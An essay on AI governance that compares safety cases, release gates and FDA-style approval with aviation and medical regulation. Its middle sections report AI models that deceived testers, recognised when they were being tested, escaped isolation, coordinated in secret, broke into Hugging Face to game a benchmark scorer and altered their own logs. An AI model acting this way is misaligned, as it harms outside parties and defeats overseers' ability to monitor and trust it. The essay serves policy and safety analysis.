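*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems presented the work as finished although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. He recommended shorter cases, written by people who know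 the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger.

Serious interest in safety cases for advanced AI began in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) described four arguments a developer might make: that its system can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers could already write rudimentary cases but would probably need research breakthroughs for future systems, because they can't see how the models work inside or predict all their uses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

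*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that these proposals borrow the name and basic idea but differ greatly from established practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concedes part of this. The company wants structured safety documents before any large reinforcement learning run continues, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

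The Nimrod shows that following established practice closely doesn't guarantee a sound safety case. Its engineers could inspect the duct and the fuel pipes and had decades of maintenance records, but they still wrote the safety case to support a conclusion they had already reached. An AI company that has announced a release date faces the same temptation and has much less to inspect. Safety cases transfer with changes, provided that someone who doesn't want the release reads them and can reject them.

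### A release gate that closed

Product developers in many industries use gates, reviews that a product must pass before moving to the next stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds a similar idea in AI companies' policies, which include commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI described its gates on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages, and the company reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move. The summary of the stages below roughly follows the one by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). In it, "alignment" means training the model to behave as its developers intend, and "classifiers" are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

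| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

The middle stage, when employees use the model, is a sensible addition to the older pattern of testing and then selling. The model can then access the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI treats moving it out of isolation as a large change in risk, even though no customers are involved.

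OpenAI had already shown that it would stop a release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was due out in October 2026 and that OpenAI expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

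This is real evidence that a release gate can stop a product. The company had a finished product, a planned date and strong competitors, and it still gave up the release. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, thought it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

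But one rejection can't show how many unsafe models the gate lets through. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the outcome but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group only recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations. A company can also change its rules, whereas a device maker can't drop design reviews when they become inconvenient. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it, but dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

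### Products that recognise a test

A gate can be no more reliable than its tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, even a long record of clean tests can mislead. After 3,000 tests without a dangerous action, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but this bound applies only to situations that the model identifies as tests.

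The older regimes never had to allow for products that behave differently when tested, because a brake pad wears the same way on a test rig as on a road. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's fraud, in which the company sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. But a model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no specific line of code to find.

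Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. AI developers can do something similar by comparing test results with records of real use. But those records come from people already using the model, so they arrive too late to help decide whether to release it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Even a perfect release gate would not have prevented the most serious failure of this kind so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that led the attack, which was an internal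 prototype.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that can act on their own. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

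The incident began because some of the benchmark's tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents given those tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring program to also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI had not turned that check on.

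Device makers would recognise part of this, because ISO 13485 requires them to validate the software they use for testing. But a faulty test rig normally produces a wrong measurement, and here it set off an attack on another company. The agents also altered small parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the records METR evaluated. Every regime described so far relies on records, and none had to guard against the possibility that the product might edit them.

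OpenAI did not learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack peaked, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the following day.

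METR's investigators worked from OpenAI's data and could not examine the company's response, which was outside their agreed scope. They had to rely heavily on AI to read the agents' long records, so the exact counts may be a little off. But OpenAI accepts the main point, that an unreleased model harmed an outsider during a test.

### Permits for unfinished aircraft and devices

Aviation and medicine have rules for products still in development, because an unfinished aircraft or heart valve can kill someone. In the United States, an aircraft that has not earned its normal certificate can fly with an experimental one. The applicant tells the FAA the purpose, estimated number and location of the flights. Pilots must stay in an assigned area until they have shown that the aircraft is controllable, and they can't carry paying passengers. They also need special permission to fly over densely populated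 places.

To test a device that poses a significant risk on patients, a maker needs approval from the FDA and an ethics board. The FDA has 30 days to object. Patients must give informed consent. The maker must investigate any unexpected injury and report it within ten working days, and must stop the trial if it finds an unreasonable risk.

OpenAI needed no comparable permit for its July tests. Hugging Face, unlike a patient in a trial, had not agreed to take part.

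A permit for testing powerful models could borrow most of these conditions. The developer would state the purpose of the test, the number of agents, the network they must stay in, and who can stop them. The assigned flight area is the hardest condition to transfer. A test pilot wants to stay inside it, and fuel limits how far the aircraft can go, but an agent that finds a gap in its isolation can reach computers on another continent in a second. The developer would therefore have to prove before the test that the boundary holds.

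OpenAI's new arrangements show what such evidence might look like. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the company surrounds research models with three layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. It monitors everything the models do, and a central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, a research model still got limited internet access. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so a faster switch would not shorten the time people take to decide. Afterwards the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

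All of this is voluntary, and it is unclear how far EU law could require it. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that a developer's internal tests are outside the Act, even if they go badly wrong. The main argument against this view is that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing those models, as well as from selling and using them. The duty to address development risks would have little effect if all development were exempt.

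The Act does not exempt "testing in real-world conditions", but it defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended a trial on Hugging Face's computers. The duty to reduce development risks is a stronger argument for applying the Act. It is strongest for a model that the company also sells, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was on the market by late August. It is weaker for the prototype that led the attack. Legislators could remove most of the doubt by limiting the exemption to tests whose effects stay inside the developer's own systems.

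### Should governments approve AI models as FDA approves drugs?

Some people want governments to go further and approve powerful models before release. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. The usual comparison is with drugs. Since 1938, US law has required drug makers to show that a product is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works.

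The main attraction of requiring approval is that the developer has to produce the evidence. Drug companies pay for large trials because they can't sell a drug without them, and AI companies would have a similar reason to improve their tests. Approval would also give the decision to someone who loses nothing if the release is late. Because every developer would face the same rule, a careful one would lose less by waiting. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it pointed to the danger of one company stopping while others continue.

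Critics reply that the FDA approves a drug for a stated disease, so its approach still depends on an intended use, which general-purpose models lack. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives several reasons why simply copying the FDA's approach would suit AI badly. The product is hard to define, many of the possible harms are too poorly understood to estimate, and responsibility is spread among the developer, the companies that adapt the model and the people who use it. A drug trial can count heart attacks in two groups of patients, but there is no comparable trial for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

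Another objection is that reviews cause delay, and people also suffer when a useful product arrives late. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone, so a review lasting months would still be running when several successors came out. Large companies can also afford long applications more easily than small ones, and may help write the rules. Barez raised the danger of this kind of regulatory capture in his comments on GPT-6.1 Astra.

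"FDA-style" is also ambiguous, because the 510(k) route, which clears a medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, requires much less evidence than the approval of a new drug. If a regulator approved each AI model because it was about as safe as the last, small losses in safety could add up over successive models, a problem known in clinical trials as bio-creep.

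Governments are already intervening without a settled procedure. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Informal requests like this can delay a release, but a company can't prepare for them as it would for a published standard. OpenAI has since supported stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release, though an evaluator wouldn't necessarily have the power to block a release.

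The critics are right that no agency could certify a general-purpose model as safe for everything. But an agency could decide narrower questions, such as whether a developer has shown that its model and safeguards keep help with biological weapons below a set level. Regulators of medicine, hiring and cars would remain responsible for those uses. Training and internal tests would need a separate permit, since approval at release would not have stopped the July attack. The best remaining objection is that today's tests are too weak to support a confident decision, but AI companies already use those tests to decide what to release, so leaving the decision to them doesn't avoid the problem.
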